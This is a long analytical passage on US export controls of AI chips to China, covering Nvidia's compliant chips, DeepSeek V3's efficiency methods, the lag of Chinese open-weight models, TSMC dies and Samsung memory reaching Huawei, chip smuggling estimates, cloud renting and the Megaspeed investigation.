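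Each time, Nvidia cut only the features that the rule measured. When BIS stopped measuring link speed, Nvidia restored it to the full 900 gigabytes per second.

The 2023 limits were still much stricter than those of 2022. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that by 2025 Nvidia's fastest chip had 3.54 times the total processing performance of the best chip the 2022 rule would have allowed into China, and 23.6 times that of the H20. Per dollar, it had only 5.16 times the H20's performance. Both gaps would keep growing if the limits stayed the same, because Nvidia's newest chips get faster every year.

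### What the limits left out

Neither version of the rule limited memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read from the memory beside it. The H20 reads from memory about 19 percent faster than the H100. BIS restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory in December 2024, but the restriction does not apply to memory already packaged with a processor.

Memory bandwidth matters most for running a model. A chatbot writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's parameters, the numbers set in training. For a model with 70 billion parameters that fill 70 gigabytes, this takes the H20 17.5 milliseconds and the H100 21. The calculations for one token take the H20 about half a millisecond, so its slow processor hardly matters. With a single user, the H20 could write up to 57 tokens a second and the H100 up to 48.

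The H20 loses this advantage when many people use the model at once, because the chip can read the parameters once and use them for everybody. With about 37 simultaneous users, the H20's calculations take as long as its reading, and beyond that its processor is the bottleneck. The H100 reaches that point at nearly 300 users. These figures leave out the record of each conversation, which the chip also has to read and cannot share between users, so long conversations favour the H20 again.

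Fast reading also helps to train some models. Reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, learn partly by attempting huge numbers of problems and being scored on each attempt. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, a 2025 paper by Zhao, Deng and colleagues at DeepSeek, calls the speed of generating these attempts a critical bottleneck. When BIS wrote its formulas, training and running a model were easier to tell apart. Rules that mainly measured calculation speed became less suitable as developers began to train reasoning models.

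### How DeepSeek trained V3

DeepSeek belongs to High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that uses AI to trade. The fund had more than 10,000 A100s by mid-2022, before the controls. Only four other Chinese companies, all large technology companies, had that many at the time.

DeepSeek (2024) reported that it trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, and that V3 performed about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading American models. R1, a reasoning model that used the same design, followed in January 2025 and made the company famous.

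The training took 2.788 million chip-hours, or about eight weeks on 2,048 chips. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $5.576 million. This figure covers only the official training run, though many people took it for the cost of developing V3. DeepSeek states that it leaves out earlier research and experiments. It also leaves out buying the chips and paying the staff. Allen cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had spent $1.63 billion on servers and owned about 60,000 Nvidia chips, including 10,000 H100s that nobody could legally sell to China.

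Still, V3 was cheap to train for its quality. Four methods explain much of this.

**Sparse expert layers.** In an ordinary language model, every token uses every parameter. Most of V3's layers instead contain 256 small networks, called experts, and a routing step sends each token to eight of them. Every token also passes through one additional shared expert. V3 therefore uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one token. Zhao and colleagues put the training computation at 250 billion operations per token, against 2,448 billion for Llama 3.1 405B, a model from the American company Meta that uses all its parameters for every token.

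**Compressed attention memory.** To write each new token, a model uses stored data about every earlier token in the conversation. V3 compresses this data to 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for the Llama model. A 100,000-token conversation takes up 7 gigabytes in V3 and 52 in Llama, and an H800 has only 80 gigabytes of memory. Compression saves little in training but lets each chip serve more users.

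DeepSeek trained with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which can double the speed and saves memory but lets rounding errors build up. To limit these errors, it scaled the numbers in small groups, so that one extreme value would not spoil the precision of the others, and kept the most sensitive steps at higher precision. In tests on smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25 percent of the error with 16-bit numbers.

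**Overlapped communication.** DeepSeek spread the experts in each layer over eight machines, so tokens constantly had to travel between machines. By default, the chips would have spent about as long exchanging data as calculating. DeepSeek wrote a scheduling method, DualPipe, that handles two pieces of work together, so that a chip calculates on one while the data for the other is in transit. It also limited each token to experts on at most four machines. Up to 20 of the 132 processing units on each H800 were used only to move data, which left fewer for calculation.

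### Whether scarcity produced these methods

Efficiency gains support the backfire argument only if the controls caused them. Angela Zhang, a law professor whom Allen quotes, calls China's efficiency gains "a direct response" to the restrictions.

The evidence that export controls led to most of V3's methods is weak. DeepSeek cites earlier versions of nearly all of them. Google researchers had built large models with sparse experts by 2021, and Nvidia's software already supported 8-bit training. DeepSeek's main contribution was to make these techniques work together in a very large model. That is an achievement, but any company that pays for computing would want the same savings. Allen adds that High-Flyer had worked on computing efficiency for years before the controls, because a trading firm can profit from being a fraction of a second faster than its rivals.

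The controls more clearly influenced how DeepSeek dealt with the slow links. Zhao and colleagues write that the H800's reduced bandwidth led them to avoid tensor parallelism, a common way of splitting each calculation between chips, and to rely more on the network between machines. But the controls had not slowed that network. A company with H100s would also have had to move tokens between machines, and DeepSeek reports that DualPipe saves time even where communication is light. So only part of this work was a response to the controls, and that part mostly recovered performance that the H100's faster links would have provided.

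V3 is also a poor test of what scarcity does, because the H800 had the full computing power of the H100 and Nvidia sold it legally for most of a year. DeepSeek may have been limited more by the number of chips it had. Zhao and colleagues designed a network for up to 16,384 chips, but "policy and regulatory constraints" kept it to just over 2,000. This is hard to reconcile with the SemiAnalysis estimate, unless DeepSeek used most of its chips for other work or the estimate is too high.

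Better evidence for Zhang's view comes from *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026), which found that researchers across China shifted after October 2022 towards subjects such as compressing models and running them efficiently. Around major US policy announcements, Chinese developers also increased their copying of openly available language-model software to work on, by much more than American developers did. Jin and colleagues describe these as associations, not proof of cause. ChatGPT came out a few weeks after the October 2022 rule and changed what AI researchers worked on everywhere. Chinese companies may also have favoured cheap, open models to win users from established American rivals. Even so, the timing and the choice of subjects fit the idea that a shortage of chips pushed some Chinese researchers towards efficiency.

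In July 2024, Liang Wenfeng said that DeepSeek's main problem was chip bans, not money. DeepSeek had already published its sparse experts and compressed memory in its V2 model by then. His statement does not settle the question, because the bans could have hurt DeepSeek overall while also making its engineers more resourceful. But he was in a better position than almost anyone to judge whether the gains made up for the losses, and he evidently thought they did not.

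Allen reports that Liang also said Chinese companies needed two to four times as much computing power to get the same results, and attributes this to their using H800s instead of H100s. The gap seems too large for the H800 alone to explain, since DeepSeek says it hid nearly all the communication time. If other disadvantages explain part of the gap, better chips would not have closed all of it.

Some of DeepSeek's success may have come from American models. Developers can train a model on another model's answers, a technique called distillation, which costs much less than developing the same abilities independently. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it was reviewing signs that DeepSeek had done this with its models. Allen finds the evidence quite strong, partly because early DeepSeek models often identified themselves as ChatGPT. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model could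 have picked up the phrase from the many ChatGPT answers posted on the internet. The more DeepSeek relied on distillation, the weaker the evidence V3 provides of its efficiency.

### Who gains from published methods

DeepSeek described its methods in detail, and American companies quickly began to adapt them. Suppose an American laboratory has 100 units of computing power and a Chinese one has 20, and a published method doubles what each can do. The Chinese laboratory now has the equivalent of 40 units and the American one 200, so the American lead is still five to one.

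Companies may not all gain equally, though. Some American companies had already discovered some of these methods and kept them secret, so they learned less from DeepSeek than its Chinese competitors did. Workarounds for slow links are also less useful to a company that has fast ones. But a saving that takes a lot of engineering is worth more to a company with more chips. Allen thinks American companies could gain more than Chinese ones overall. Nobody has measured this, but it is plausible for running models, where a company with more chips can use the same saving to serve more paying customers.

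DeepSeek's methods did not reduce demand for chips, although some investors had feared they would when Nvidia lost more than $600 billion of market value in one day. The price of renting H100s on Amazon's cloud rose after R1 came out because customers wanted to run DeepSeek's models. People find more uses for AI when each answer takes less computing, so a chip shortage can remain just as serious after a large gain in efficiency.

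### How far behind Chinese models are

The best Chinese models are now closer to the American ones than R1 was. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the gap in days between closed models and open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight. For each open-weight model, he took its score on an index of test results and found the date when a closed model available to the public first scored as high.

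| Open-weight model | Developer | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta, US | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek, China | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot, China | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot, China | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon, US | 175 |

By 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro had fallen 93 days behind American models, because no better open-weight model had come out since its release on 4 November. The release date slightly overstates Moonshot's lag. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) notes that customers could already use the model over the internet on 23 October, when it would have been 52 days behind. But American companies may have had better models that they had not released.

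Amazon has far better access to Nvidia's chips than Moonshot does, yet Amazon's best open-weight model was almost three months further behind than Moonshot's. A company's rank depends on much more than its supply of chips, so the gap between open and closed models is only a rough measure of the export controls' effect.

Other tests show a wider gap. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January 2026, similar to the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks that appeared after R1, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can prepare models for public test questions, so the public scores probably overstate open models' abilities somewhat.

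Results from real use also suggest caution. Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked first among open-weight models but only thirteenth overall in more than 17,500 sessions in which people used AI agents for their own tasks, according to the Chinese news report *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026).

In cybersecurity, one of the AI abilities that most worry Washington, the gap is larger than Raschka's general figure. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's October 2026 estimate for Epoch AI, compared closed models with GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. AISI, the British government's AI testing institute, had put the previous version, GLM-5.2, four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months for earlier open-weight models. CAISI, its American counterpart, judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" at cybersecurity than the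 strongest closed American models.

So Chinese developers have stayed within a few months of the leaders for nearly two years, although the rules have kept them from buying Nvidia's best chips since 2022. Some supporters of the controls expected the gap in model quality to widen by now, but public tests give little sign of that. We can't tell from these figures how good Chinese models would have been with unlimited chips.

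The gap could still widen. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), a forecast from the newsletter Interconnects, identifies an area that closed laboratories could dominate, possibly by training directly on feedback from their users. That would favour companies with many users and enough chips to serve them. According to the forecast, the long-run outcome depends more on economics than on ability, since only companies with real revenue from AI will be able to keep paying for better models. Allen and McGuire's forecast of a growing lead for American chips also suggests a wider gap.

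### Matching a model and serving it

A developer needs to train a model only once to match a competitor, and can save computing power by using published methods and perhaps answers from the competitor's model. Serving the model to customers takes more chips as the number of users grows. A country can therefore be three months behind in model quality and much further behind in how many people and businesses can use its models.

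Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses about 104 billion of them for each token, almost three times as many as V3 uses. Even in heavily compressed form, it takes up about 1.4 terabytes, according to 问舟. An H20 has 96 gigabytes of memory, so a company would need at least fifteen of them to hold one copy. Few organisations can run the model well, although anyone may download it.

Zhao and colleagues calculated that V3 could generate at most 67 tokens a second for each user on machines connected by the kind of network DeepSeek had, and about 1,200 on Nvidia's newer GB200 system, which joins 72 chips with very fast links. Real systems are slower than these theoretical limits, but the gap suggests that comparing chips by calculation speed alone, as the export rules do, can understate the advantage of the newest systems for running models.

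Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's new AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. Chinese companies can also rent computing power abroad, so they have more than the 10 percent figure suggests, but the difference is still very large. This difference also affects research, because a laboratory that needs its chips to serve customers has fewer left for experiments.

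How much this matters depends on what the controls are for. A military or intelligence agency that wants one very capable model for a few thousand analysts needs relatively few chips, and the controls have delayed its access to such a model by months at most. The chip shortage does much more to limit how widely Chinese companies and government bodies can use AI, or how many AI agents they can run at once, and efficient models have only partly made up for it.

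## Processor dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung that reached China

Chinese companies that could not get enough Nvidia chips could buy Huawei's Ascend instead. In 2024 and 2025, many of the Ascend's processor dies came from TSMC in Taiwan and most of its high-bandwidth memory (HBM) came from Samsung in South Korea, though analysts usually counted it as a Chinese chip.

### The die inside Huawei's card

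TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020, when new US rules took effect. Outsiders therefore assumed that SMIC made the Ascend 910B, a later Huawei AI chip. Tom's Hardware, for example, reported that the chip's die was believed to come from one of SMIC's 7-nanometre processes.

TechInsights, a Canadian research firm, bought one of Huawei's accelerator cards and sanded down the processor to examine the circuits, according to heise online's *Surprise*. It found that TSMC had made the die, and the news came out in October 2024. BNN Bloomberg (2024) took this as a sign that China still could not reliably make enough advanced chips of its own.

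TSMC informed the Taiwanese and US governments. It also stopped shipping to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer whose order matched the die in Huawei's card, according to TweakTown's *Huawei Ascend 910B AI chip has secret TSMC chip inside*. Sophgo has denied doing business with Huawei.

Few people had expected this route. Even after the discovery, Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest AI processors were allegedly made by TSMC* argued that Huawei could not have used an intermediary to get such a complex design past TSMC.

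### How many dies, and what they cost

Lennart Heim of the research organisation RAND estimates in Claims Journal (2025) that TSMC made nearly three million chips to the design that Sophgo ordered, and that they probably ended up with Huawei. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis study by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), gives a figure of more than 2.9 million, and Allen's CSIS paper on DeepSeek gives a lower one of more than two million.

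The 910B uses one die and its successor, the 910C, uses two. If no dies failed during packaging, two million would be enough for one million 910Cs, and 2.9 million would be enough for 1.45 million.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei paid roughly $500 million for the wafers, or about $170 per die. US law allows a fine of up to twice the value of an illegal sale, which fits an April 2025 report that TSMC might have to pay $1 billion or more. Notebookcheck later wrote that TSMC had been fined $1 billion, but the April report described only a possible penalty.

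### The foundry due diligence rule

Even before the discovery, BIS had required foundries from October 2023 to investigate any order for a chip with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors, the tiny switches that make up its circuits.

By January 2025 BIS had decided that this was not enough. Some chips below the transistor limit exceeded the performance limits. Customers could lie about what a chip could do, and their contracts could forbid the foundry to study the design. A customer could also order dies just under the transistor limit and have another company package them into something more powerful. A foundry that makes only the dies for a two-die chip like the 910C never sees the whole processor.

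BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) shifted the burden of proof. A foundry must now presume that any chip it makes on an advanced node, roughly 16 nanometres or below, is a restricted data-centre chip that needs a licence. This matters, as ArentFox Schiff points out, because some chips that are not meant for data centres would otherwise need none. In the original version, a foundry could overcome the presumption if one of these conditions held:

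- BIS had approved the chip's designer. The first list had 33 companies, including Nvidia, Apple and MediaTek.
- The designer had its headquarters in Taiwan or a country that cooperates with US export controls, had no Chinese parent, and gave the foundry information about itself. The foundry had to report this to BIS every quarter.
- An approved packaging company confirmed that the finished chip had few enough transistors.

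BIS chose the process node and the number of transistors because foundries and packagers can check both, but often have to rely on what the customer tells them about a chip's performance. For designers that BIS had not yet approved, the foundry also had to fill in a vetting form, with questions such as whether anyone appeared to be overpaying.

This rule would probably have stopped Sophgo's order, since BIS does not approve Chinese designers and a packager would have had to vouch for the finished chip. But *美, 수출통제 강화에 삼성·TSMC, 중국행 첨단 칩 일부 출하 중단* (박, 2026) reports that other Chinese companies kept buying advanced chips without a licence by getting packagers to confirm that the chips were not restricted. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) reports that BIS restricted the packaging route in November 2026 to stop Chinese companies from using shell companies outside China.

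Samsung and TSMC then held back some chips for Chinese customers until they could get licences. Samsung's customers include ByteDance and the chip business of the search company Baidu. The affected chips include phone chips, but nobody has confirmed the total number.

The phone chips also matter for AI. Patel and colleagues argued in 2025 that SMIC could give more capacity to AI chips because Chinese phone makers could still use TSMC. If those phone makers now have to use SMIC, their orders will compete with Huawei's AI chips for the same production lines. SMIC would also gain new customers and more practice, as critics of the controls would expect. Either effect may be small, since an industry source quoted by 박 thinks Washington will probably license phone chips after some delay.

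It is unclear whether Huawei still gets anything from TSMC. TechInsights later found a TSMC die in a 910C too, but TSMC said it was the same die TechInsights had examined in October 2024, not a newer one. Patel and colleagues believe that Huawei has also used shell companies to get network switches and server processors from TSMC, some made on a more advanced node than the Ascend dies. That would free SMIC to make more AI chips.

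### Thirteen million stacks of memory

Huawei needed memory to use the dies, and most of it arrived before any countrywide ban. BIS announced controls on HBM on 2 December 2024, in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls*. Sellers had until 31 December to comply fully, and the press had been reporting for months that controls were coming.

Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung directly supplied China with 11.4 million memory stacks, 7 million of them in the month between the announcement and the deadline. Other suppliers and indirect shipments brought the total to about 13 million. Some of Samsung's Chinese customers passed their memory on to Huawei, even though it was on the Entity List.

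A 910C uses eight stacks, so 13 million would be enough for about 1.6 million chips, or about 750,000 without the 7 million stacks that arrived in the last month. The difference overstates what BIS could have achieved by enforcing the rule at once, because buyers who expected no grace period would have bought more beforehand. But memory takes months to manufacture, so Samsung must have already had most of those 7 million stacks in storage or production at the time of the announcement. A shorter deadline would have left it less time to ship them.

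### Why buyers stockpile before a rule

In a made-up example, a stack of memory costs $250, and keeping it for a year costs another $75 in interest, storage and lost value as newer memory comes out. If a ban would raise the price to $750, stocking up saves the buyer $500 when the ban comes, so it is worthwhile on average if the chance of a ban is more than 15 percent. A few press reports that a rule is coming may therefore be enough to make buyers stock up.

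The seller also has a reason to hurry, because it is about to lose the customer. Samsung's reason was particularly strong because, according to Patel and colleagues, it had memory to sell and had failed to become a supplier for Western AI chips.

BIS could give less notice. It allowed 15 days for the foundry due diligence rule, and the November 2026 rule took effect three days after BIS filed it for public inspection, according to Morrison Foerster. But companies need time to work out which of their products a rule covers, and US officials need to talk to allies whose companies will lose sales, which makes leaks more likely. Short notice also doesn't affect goods that buyers have already stockpiled because of earlier rumours.

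### How long the stock lasts

The number of months a stockpile lasts is its size divided by how much it shrinks each month, which is the amount companies use minus any new supply. Epoch AI assumes that 80 percent of the 13 million memory stacks went to Huawei and that 20 percent of chips fail during packaging. At that failure rate, each working 910C uses up ten stacks instead of eight, and each working 910B uses up five instead of four.

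Huawei's 10.4 million memory stacks would last about 21 months if it made 50,000 910C chips a month, or about 10 months if it made 100,000. If smuggling brought in another 200,000 stacks a month, the stock would last almost 35 months at the slower production rate.

Epoch AI's estimate of what Huawei had left at the start of 2026, converted from gigabytes into stacks, works like this:

| Step | Millions of stacks |
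|---|---|
| Foreign memory in China before the controls | 13.0 |
| Huawei's share, at 80 percent | 10.4 |
| Used for 300,000 910Bs in late 2024 and 2025 | −1.5 |
| Used for 610,000 910Cs in the same period | −6.1 |
| Left at the start of 2026 | 2.8 |

The remaining 2.8 million stacks would be enough for 280,000 910Cs. Epoch AI raises this estimate to 430,000 because smuggled memory probably replaced some of the stock Huawei would otherwise have used in 2025.

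The smuggling estimate is the weakest part of the calculation. Patel and colleagues allege that two companies, CoAsia Electronics and Faraday, got HBM into China by attaching it to chips that did not work, though they think this has stopped. Epoch AI treats unusually high revenue at the two companies as a sign of smuggling, converts it into memory at an assumed price of $15 per gigabyte, and calls the result "highly speculative".

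In September 2025, Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis expected Huawei's stockpiled memory to run out by the end of that year, while Epoch AI expects it to run out during 2026. Much of the gap could come from different estimates of how many chips Huawei made. Patel and colleagues put shipments at 507,000 chips in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025, about 400,000 more than Epoch AI subtracts from the stock. If all those chips used stockpiled memory, and Epoch AI's other assumptions are right, Huawei would have entered 2026 with enough for fewer than 60,000 910Cs. That figure is probably too low, since some of the 2024 chips must have used memory that Huawei bought earlier.

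Any HBM left is less useful than it used to be, because most of it is an older type that does not fit the high-bandwidth version of Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950. Patel and colleagues expected the TSMC dies to run out by about June 2026, but SMIC could replace those more easily. In trade talks in 2025, China asked the United States to relax its controls on HBM, but not those on lithography machines or access to TSMC. This is good evidence that memory had become the tighter constraint.

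### What counts as Chinese output

By SemiAnalysis's figures, Huawei's chip shipments rose by 59 percent from 2024 to 2025. That growth could have happened with very little progress in Chinese chipmaking, because TSMC had supplied 2.9 million dies. The chips from those two years needed about 2 million working dies, or 2.5 million if a fifth failed in packaging. In practice Huawei used dies from both TSMC and SMIC, and shipment figures do not show how many came from each.

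Hardly any of the Ascend chips from 2024 and 2025 had both a processor die and HBM from China, because Chinese companies had produced very little HBM by then.

In the simple account of the controls' effects, most of these chips therefore belong under rerouted supply (R), not extra domestic output (S). Without the controls, Huawei could have bought the same dies and memory openly, and probably more of them. An analyst who counts every Ascend chip as domestic output will mistake what was largely leakage through the controls for a sign that they backfired.

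The same figures can also hide progress. By September 2025, Patel and colleagues thought SMIC could make far more Ascend dies than Huawei had memory for. They forecast that Huawei's output would fall to about 300,000 chips in 2026 as the foreign HBM ran out, even though SMIC was improving. Epoch AI instead expects 1.5 million, half of them redesigned to use a slower kind of memory that China can make in quantity. Because of that redesign, the stock of foreign HBM is not a fixed limit on Huawei's output.

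These parts may also have helped China replace foreign chips later. Smuggled Nvidia chips take sales from Huawei, but TSMC's dies and Samsung's memory gave Huawei more chips to sell. Chinese developers could start writing software for the Ascend and finding its faults before Chinese factories could supply all the parts. When the stocks run out, Huawei will keep the customers and software it gained if it can find enough memory to keep supplying those customers.

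## Resellers and rented computing in Singapore, Malaysia and Taiwan

Huawei needed foreign dies and memory to build its chips, but many Chinese companies wanted finished Nvidia chips. They bought them from smugglers or rented them in data centres abroad. Smuggling broke US law, while renting was largely legal until November 2026.

### How a server reaches its buyer

Nvidia sells few chips directly to the people who use them. Most go first to server builders, including Dell, Supermicro and Taiwanese companies such as Foxconn and Quanta, and then often to distributors. A server may change owners several times before anyone uses it, and Nvidia may know only the first owner.

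According to its annual report, Nvidia billed about 18 percent of its revenue (about $24 billion) to customers in Singapore in the year to January 2025 but shipped less than 2 percent (less than $2.6 billion) there. Many international companies handle their purchasing from Singapore, so the gap is not in itself evidence of smuggling. For example, an American company adds to the gap when it pays through its Singapore office and installs the servers in Ohio.

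Many new data centres are going up in Malaysia. Fortune (2025) reported that in March 2025 the country's trade minister, Zafrul Aziz, said Washington had asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips. The US wanted servers to reach the data centres that had ordered them and not "suddenly move to another ship".

Customs records give some reason to worry about smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. A smuggler has to deceive the exporting country but has little reason to hide the chips from China's customs, because selling them is legal in China. The records could also disagree for innocent reasons. If a Malaysian company sells a server through Hong Kong, China may count it as an import from Malaysia while Malaysia counts it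 as an export to Hong Kong.

Individual shipments are much harder to trace. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit trade, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million, less than half a percent of the gap in the Malaysian figures, but C4ADS could count only chips named in the paperwork. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought 56 restricted chips over about six months. Most of these buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry.

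### Estimates of smuggling

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024, with a possible range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. CNAS extrapolated from cases reported by six news organisations. It also found 132 advertisements for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' figures implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, but CNAS considered them unreliable.

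Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) gives the most detailed estimate. It combines two calculations and puts the total at 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI based one estimate of chip smuggling to China on indictments and press investigations, which allege that about 157,000 chips were diverted from the legal supply chain. These were equivalent to 282,000 H100s because many were newer and faster. Epoch AI lowered this figure because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. It then scaled the result up to account for undetected smuggling, assuming that known cases made up about a quarter of the total, and arrived at about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

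The other calculation starts with the dealers who sell the chips in China. Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of dealers in 2024 (38 to 150) by the number of chips each might sell in a year (roughly 200 to 12,000). It then added chips that buyers imported without a dealer, and got about 700,000 H100-equivalents.

| Estimate | Period | Central figure (H100-equivalents) | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
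| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 159,000 | 64,000–419,000 |
| ChinaTalk | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 663,000 | 294,000–1.6 million |

These estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk based its figure on CNAS's estimate, and Epoch AI borrowed much of its method for counting dealers from CNAS.

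The assumption about undetected smuggling affects the estimate most. Epoch AI based it partly on tax evasion, where investigators detect about 25 percent, and corporate fraud, where they detect about 33 percent. Nobody knows whether they detect chip smuggling at similar rates. The calculation from diverted chips would give about 165,000 H100-equivalents if the known cases were 80 percent of the total, and about 1.3 million if they were 10 percent. Two cases, involving Supermicro and the Singaporean company Megaspeed, also make up nearly nine tenths of the alleged total, so a court ruling on either could change the estimate a lot.

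By Epoch AI's count, smuggling roughly tripled between 2024 and 2025. Part of the increase came after April 2025, when the US stopped sales of the H20 and left Chinese buyers with fewer legal options. Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China* describes a Financial Times investigation into the trade that followed. Nvidia replied that it had no evidence of diversion and that building data centres from smuggled products was not worthwhile.

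### The prosecutions

By November 2026, US prosecutors under the Trump administration had charged 17 people in six smuggling investigations, according to a joint statement by the Departments of Commerce and Justice (2026).

In the largest case, prosecutors accuse Supermicro employees, including an executive, of sending $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia servers to a front company. They allege that most of the servers then went on to China, but in the indictment they specify only $510 million worth as having arrived, in April and May 2025. Epoch AI therefore assumed that between half and all of the $2.5 billion worth reached China.

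Other cases are much smaller. One, against the company Hao Global, ended in a plea deal over 1,776 H100s. In Singapore, prosecutors charged three people with fraud over servers worth $390 million. When Epoch AI published its estimate, courts had not yet ruled on most of the allegations it included.

Prosecutions usually come after the chips have reached China, so their main value is to deter others. Fortune (2026) concluded in May that the controls had caught some of the trade but not stopped it.

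### Renting chips that stay abroad

A Chinese company that rents computing power sends its data and programs to a data centre in another country and gets back the results. The chips never enter China. Renting works about as well as owning the chips for training an AI model, but a drone or missile that has to react instantly needs a chip on board.

The law treated buying and renting differently. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) explains that since November 2023 a Chinese company's foreign subsidiaries have also needed a licence to receive advanced chips. A subsidiary in Singapore therefore could not buy a server of H100s without a licence, but it could rent the same server from a Malaysian company. A data centre executive in Singapore told TechSpot that this was "an obvious choice" for Chinese customers.

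In *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, a Carnegie Endowment article, Tan (2026) gives several examples of Chinese companies getting access to Nvidia chips abroad. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, in an Indonesian data centre. Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 Blackwell chips. Alibaba and ByteDance trained their newest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Chinese companies could also legally rent from data centres in the United States, but Tan thinks they preferred other countries because US authorities could monitor them more easily on US soil.

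Published figures for how much computing China rents run from about 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents, both from King's *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (2026). The upper figure is what Chinese companies could rent in principle. To get it, King started with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon had sold or installed since 2022, then subtracted chips in China, chips owned by companies that don't rent them out, and chips that American AI laboratories were using.

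The lower figure adds up what China is known to rent, mainly from press reports. The range is wide because cloud companies do not publish how much they rent to Chinese customers and, as far as King knows, do not tell the US government either. The lower end is more likely, because Chinese customers would have to rent every available chip in the world to reach 9 million. King thinks the true figure is probably near 670,000 if the press reports are right. ChinaTalk's analysts estimated about one million.

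The US government had reasons not to restrict rented computing. Tan notes that it earned American companies money, may have let US intelligence agencies see what Chinese developers were doing, and left the government able to threaten restrictions later. The House of Representatives has twice passed a bill to control rented computing, but the first version stalled in the Senate.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, advised BIS against controlling rentals some years ago. It expected a control to speed up China's self-sufficiency and leave the US knowing less about Chinese AI. It also argued that a control would achieve little while China was not far behind other countries in computing performance. That gap has since become large, so this part of its argument now supports a control.

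### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia, according to press reports cited by C4ADS. American and Singaporean authorities have been investigating it for about two years. The dates below come from the two US departments, *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* (Greenwood and Cameron, 2026), and *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (The Straits Times, 2026).

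| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | The US Commerce Department begins to investigate Megaspeed for possible export control violations |
| February 2025 | Singapore begins its own inquiry, into suspected false declarations about server purchases |
| May 2025 | Commerce investigators ask Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed |
| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list; US and Singaporean officials inspect the company and interview its chief executive, Alice Huang. The US Justice Department later takes over the lead in a criminal investigation |
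| 30 August 2025 | Alice Huang leaves Megaspeed |
| 12 November 2026 | Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia's chief executive after press reports that he had an affair with Alice Huang |
| 16 November 2026 | The two US departments publish an account of their investigation |

The main allegation about chips is based on the gap between two counts. Epoch AI cites a press investigation that found Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips since 2023, in hardware worth $4.6 billion. Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 may have gone to China, but they could also have been in storage or at a site Nvidia did not visit. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none reached China. C4ADS says Megaspeed's ultimate owners may have ties to China.

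US authorities have not publicly accused Megaspeed of a specific crime, but they promise to act on "any criminal conduct that may have occurred". Megaspeed says its business is lawful.

Singapore's police found insufficient evidence that Alice Huang had committed offences over the suspected false declarations, but they warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information that played down her role in Megaspeed. Singapore has barred her from returning. The investigation of Megaspeed and six other people continues.

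Singapore says its inquiry into Alice Huang did not concern the separate claim that she spied for China. According to a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, two people familiar with the US investigation said she was probably someone who passed on information rather than a trained spy. Reuters could not verify the allegations, and Beijing rejects them.

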